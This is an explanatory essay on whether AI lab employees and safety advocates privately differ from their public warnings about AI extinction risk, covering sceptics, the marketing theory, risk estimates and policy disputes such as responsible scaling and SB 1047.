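A lab employee could also repeat a warning she privately thinks is exaggerated. No one at a frontier lab seems to have admitted doing this, even anonymously. The sceptics who can be found state their doubts openly. In the 2025 discussion on LessWrong, an OpenAI employee called the odds that superintelligence would kill or disempower humanity in the next few decades "tiny". The employee expected dangerous systems to take a long time to build, thought many people would work to prevent a disaster once they saw it coming, and felt good about speeding up OpenAI's progress.

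More powerful people have said much the same. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. In 2023 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a journalist that he had never worried about AI and that it was no different from how microwaves work. Many academics agree that the danger is overstated, as 43 per cent of Field's respondents did.

An engineer at Meta who thinks talk of extinction is overblown agrees with her chief executive, and a professor who thinks so has many peers who agree. If hidden sceptics exist anywhere, they are most likely to be at Anthropic. An engineer there who thought her colleagues were frightening one another would have to say so to people who are deeply worried, and some of them might conclude that she did not care what happened to everyone else. But a sceptic would also have been less likely than her colleagues to apply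 for a job there.

The lack of sceptical staff in news reports proves little, because reporters have mostly been looking for staff with concerns. Suppose 1,500 of a lab's employees are alarmed and another 1,500 think the warnings are exaggerated. If one in 50 of the alarmed employees talks to a reporter but only one in 1,000 of the sceptics does, reporters will hear from about 30 alarmed people and one or two sceptics. Readers would wrongly conclude that nearly everyone with an opinion was alarmed.

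Many employees may have no firm opinion to hide, whether sceptical or alarmed. An OpenAI researcher, asked online how colleagues could disagree so much about extinction, answered that for most people a job is just a job, and that they care about pay, pleasant colleagues and their families and have no strong beliefs about where their work is leading.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have often dismissed the warnings as marketing. Ghaffary describes versions of this argument in which technology leaders talk about disaster to make their products sound powerful, to present themselves as the right people to look after those products, or to encourage rules that would help the biggest companies. If these critics are right, the people who issue the warnings must be less worried in private than they sound in public.

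Lab staff insist that they are sincere. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of surviving, and promised that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo asked whether they would still burn their shares once Anthropic's stock went on sale. These promises don't settle whether staff are sincere, because someone marketing a product would make them too. According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers of her frominside.ai interview that they should certainly distrust what she said, because the lab paid her.

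What people say in private, or do against their own interests, is more informative. The Anthropic group chat counts against the marketing theory because the employees in it sounded just as worried as Coxon did in public. Gladstone's sources asked for no publicity, and Coxon gave up his job. However, private messages between staff are not evidence of what executives think, and executives have more to gain from marketing.

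If fear sold AI in general, Nvidia would probably spread it, since few companies have gained more from the AI boom. Huang's microwave remark therefore counts against the theory. Fear may still have helped start-ups that needed investors and recruits before they had anything to sell. Altman's record fits that possibility. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and he became more cheerful as the company grew. But he might have been sincere and changed his tone because investors and lawyers asked him to, or because he had become less worried.

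A warning in a share prospectus would not prove that executives are sincere. Nolan notes that companies preparing to sell shares must disclose their risks, perhaps including existential ones. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, because a company that has warned its investors is harder to sue.

The claim that public warnings about AI risk hide private scepticism has little support. Scepticism is common among researchers, but most of the known sceptics express it publicly, and some of them run very large companies. The claim has not been tested at Anthropic, where an anonymous survey would be most likely to reveal something new.

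### One warning, many opinions

Lab staff who agree that AI could be catastrophic disagree about almost everything else. The opinions in the table are all public.

| Person | Chance of disaster | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI employee (2025) | "Tiny" in the next few decades | No pause; a ban in advance on dangerous superintelligence only |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% within a decade | Slower development, since it is becoming "too fast for us to keep safe" |
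| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and DeepMind | About 50% | Companies could each stop without waiting for the others |
| An Anthropic employee (2025) | No figure given | A worldwide halt of a few decades would beat the present course; a slowdown by a factor of five to ten might be better still |

Any of the four could sign the 2023 sentence on extinction, since even the OpenAI employee thought the risk "very much worth worrying about". But the size of the risk affects what a government should do. The OpenAI employee opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits and because computing power would build up unused, so progress might jump when the pause ended. Those drawbacks could outweigh a tiny risk, but few people would think they outweighed Irving's estimate of a one-in-two risk.

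They also differ about timing. Coxon wrote that people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which was then a little over three years away. The OpenAI employee was thinking in decades. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the current pace terrifying but did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction.

People who are equally frightened of AI still disagree about remedies. According to Slashdot, Coxon's dispute with Anthropic's leaders was over whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an end to their AI race. Some of the insiders Mills interviewed thought the problem of controlling advanced models could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones. Nanda stays at DeepMind because he believes his work directly reduces the risk, but Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight.

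Surveys of AI researchers suggest that differences over AI risk are normal. In the newest AI Impacts survey, which SMARTmania summarises, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10 per cent and the average was 18 per cent. Some researchers must therefore have given figures far above the median.

The claim that broad wording hides disagreement is well supported, but mostly because the wording is short. Someone who read only the 2023 sentence would not learn of the large disagreement among researchers and lab staff. Yet most of the people who disagree are not keeping quiet out of fear, and anyone can read their views online. Private dissent is a factor only if people leave out the remedy they want because asking for it would reduce their influence.

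### Advocates who ask for less than they want

In October 2023 Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, accused people who campaign for AI safety of hiding their real views. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, they wrote that they had met too many people who privately wanted all progress towards AGI to stop, but thought this impossible and publicly supported something milder so that others would take them seriously.

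Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to match its safeguards to its models' abilities and to pause if it cannot. Campaigners praised these policies loudly and said little about stopping. As a result, Leahy and Alfour wrote, people kept telling them that they held a minority view even among safety advocates. If they were right about what advocates privately wanted, this was pluralistic ignorance, and each advocate's caution made it harder for others to speak.

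They called this behaviour lying, and many readers objected. In a follow-up, *On lies and liars*, Alfour expressed disappointment with critics who replied that lies of omission are not lies. The critics were right on the common definition of lying, but an advocate who praises a policy without saying she thinks it hopelessly weak still misleads people about her opinion.

A more damaging reply was that the accused did not hold the opinion they were said to be hiding. Leahy and Alfour had singled out Christiano for "the loudest silence". He answered that he had never hidden his views, and that he often said the risk would be lower if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly, though he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. His opinion of the danger was public. That same month, a campaign group sent a truck around Parliament Square in London showing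 a video in which he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover.

Other commenters argued that many safety advocates sincerely preferred regulation to a halt. One thought that responsible scaling policies, if a regulator enforced them well, could bring the risk below 5 per cent. Another wanted people to state plainly that AI might be catastrophic but thought a general pause would be bad policy. This commenter said that pressing people to endorse a pause was like pressing climate scientists to endorse an end to economic growth, which could discredit what they say about the climate.

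Eli Tyre, who had talked to people in AI policy while evaluating grants, came closer to agreeing with the accusation. He thought many of them said things they believed but left out beliefs that would sound too strange. For example, they might argue for regulation because AI could help someone make a biological weapon, without mentioning that they also feared AI itself. Tyre warned that he was not closely involved in policy work. His account is hearsay, but he had less reason to exaggerate than Leahy and Alfour, who were campaigning for a halt.

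The commenters disagreed even about a statement made on camera. When a US senator asked about catastrophic risks from AI, Jason Matheny, who headed the research organisation RAND, said he didn't know. One commenter suspected him of concealing a stronger opinion. Another watched the recording and pointed out that the senator had ended by asking how soon the more serious problems might arrive, which nobody knows. The video is not enough to settle the disagreement without a record of what Matheny privately thought.

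Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a gentler version of the complaint in 2025. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner where he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including that superintelligence might wipe everyone out and that this could start within three years.

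The usual defence of moderation is that it wins influence, and Soares reports it fairly. Friends of his helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised them to write openly about extinction and to give the bill stronger powers. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for an attempt to protect big companies from competition, because nobody who expected extinction would ask for annual reports. He concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

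Moderate proposals make sense more often than Soares allows. If a mild bill has a 40 per cent chance of passing and a strong one has 10 per cent, the strong bill must do more than four times as much good to have the higher expected benefit. But those chances depend partly on what politicians have heard before, and Soares argues that they will never take extinction seriously if the experts keep talking about something else. An advocate can also tell a senator that she fears extinction, and then ask for annual reports because she thinks that they could pass.

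Soares's evidence that candour works comes mainly from the responses to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But praising a book is much easier than voting for a ban, and Soares was trying to sell copies. He also says members of Congress had praised the book privately but none would yet do so in public, which suggests that politicians censor themselves on this subject too.

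The same dispute appears in the LessWrong discussion about lab staff. The DeepMind employee declined to call publicly for a halt, partly because doing so could reduce their influence at the lab, but also because they thought a ban was unrealistic and other policies were better. The employee wrote that anyone tempted to see corruption in this should remember that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis". This employee described both motives openly, but if someone less forthcoming stayed silent, an outsider would not know why.

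Some lab staff would act differently if they knew how many others agreed with them. The Anthropic employee who favoured a halt was still making models more capable, reasoning that it was valuable for Anthropic to have influence. The employee would probably have quit if many people at other labs had felt the same way and been likely to act on it.

The DeepMind employee guessed that no more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, would publicly ask the world to shut down every lab, including their own. Ten months later, 867 people signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name on its first day, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list. But they asked only for the means to slow down, so the guess may still be right.
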